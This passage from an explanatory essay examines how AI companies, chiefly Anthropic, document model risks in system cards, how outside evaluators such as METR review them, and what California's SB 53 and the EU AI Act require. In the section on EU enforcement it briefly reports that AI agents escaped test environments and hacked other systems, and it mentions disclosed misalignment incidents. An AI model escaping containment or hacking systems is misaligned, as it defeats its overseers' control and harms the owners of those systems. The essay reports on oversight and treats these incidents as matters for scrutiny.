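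They also show how hard such a document is to read and assess. Mowshowitz called it "a rough one to fully get through" and apologised in advance for any errors of interpretation. He found many of the claims about misalignment hard to evaluate from outside. Readers also disagreed about what mattered most. The Next Web made the classifier gap its main story, while Mowshowitz gave it two paragraphs in a long review, so someone who follows only one reviewer can miss a great deal.

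Some of the evidence was missing altogether. Before publication, Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to its internal messages and documents and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything. In 24 minutes, the model wrote a review that called the misalignment chapter largely faithful but one of its sections "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents when it could have published a general description. Anthropic printed the review and called the criticisms fair. According to The Next Web, the company wrote that some of them would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time.

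In November, METR reviewed the August report and found that it had understated how much Anthropic's progress was accelerating. In August, Anthropic had written that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, also published in November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because of AI's help with research. The two figures measure different things at different times, so the second doesn't prove the first wrong. METR's review of the August report is stronger evidence that the report understated the acceleration.

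On November 10, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had reached its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Between the August report and the filing, it released the 5.1 models, Opus 5.5 and the 5.2 models. Customers had been choosing among these for weeks with an official estimate of the acceleration that outside experts considered too low.

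### Will system cards get worse?

One forecast is that the cards AI companies publish about their models will become less reliable. As AI speeds up development, staff will have less time for each card and may leave the writing to models that are only just good enough. More of the tests will use early versions of a model instead of the one that customers get. Companies will keep more secrets, so more of their claims will depend on evidence that outsiders can't see. The most worrying reason is that if the risks grow, a company will have more to lose by describing them accurately, because governments may step in.

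Experts tested an early version of Mythos Preview for help with biological weapons because expert tests take longer than automated ones. Anthropic compared the automated scores of the early and final versions and judged their dangerous abilities to be similar. The August report disclosed "Model 2", a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic uses internally and doesn't plan to release. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's review before letting staff use it was much shorter than normal, consisted mostly of discussions among key people, and relied mainly on evidence from earlier versions.

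These examples show time pressure, but not that documents are getting worse. Nobody appears to have measured the quality of system cards from year to year. Anthropic disclosed more in its August report than in its February one, which is some evidence against the forecast. AI could also improve the cards by repeating experiments and reading far more transcripts than people can, and higher stakes should attract more outside reviewers.

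Criticism that falls mainly on companies that publish a lot can have a perverse effect. The Next Web found that no rival had released anything comparable about its safeguards. Suppose two companies each have ten serious safety failures in a year, and one discloses eight while the other discloses one. Counting disclosed failures would make the more open company look eight times as dangerous. It would be fairer to ask the second company whether it has looked for the same eight problems. For instance, any AI company could say in one line whether its filters run on its contractors' traffic. Anthropic wrote that it had disclosed its failures partly to prompt other developers to check.

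### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main requirements apply to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. The report must summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

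The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. This duty can cover a system such as Model 2, which no customer will ever use. The public can't see these summaries.

SB 53 doesn't set a length or format for the summaries or require companies to state how confident they are, so a rating of "very low" with no qualifier could be acceptable. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. An honest mistake like Anthropic's claim about vetting might fall under that exemption.

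The law also defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's risk reports are about larger dangers, such as threats to human existence, and Anthropic covers the legal definition in separate documents, so readers have to consult both for complete information.

In the European Union, companies can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each of their most advanced models, normally before release. They have to justify accepting the risks, describe the conditions that would invalidate that justification, and explain how they made the decision. Anthropic's public account of why it withheld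 Mythos Preview contained little of this information.

The EU's AI Office gets the long document and can demand more evidence. Companies have to publish only a summarised version, without sensitive details, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. This division is reasonable if the Office has enough staff to read what it receives.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission's first big cases may therefore concern how companies test their models, and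 it could be some time before anyone learns how good a published summary has to be.

### Assessors inside the companies

Outside reviewers can work faster and see more if they don't have to request every document. METR tried working this way in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, when it assessed the risks from AI agents the companies used internally. At the top of *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR stated in two lines that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, so readers can tell how much the missing material matters.

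Anthropic went further in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that six METR staff now had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in the spring, its agreement let Anthropic block publication, although Anthropic neither did so nor redacted anything. Anthropic's other outside evaluators still have less access and more limited rights to publish.

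OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. When models come out weeks apart, a delayed finding may arrive after the next release and no longer apply to the model people are using.

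Anthropic's new arrangement already seems faster than the old one. METR published its assessment of acceleration on November 5, three weeks after the company announced the new access, while the spring review of five pages took nine weeks. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Readers still can't check the reasoning themselves, though they can now rely on the judgement of people who have seen the evidence and don't sell the model.
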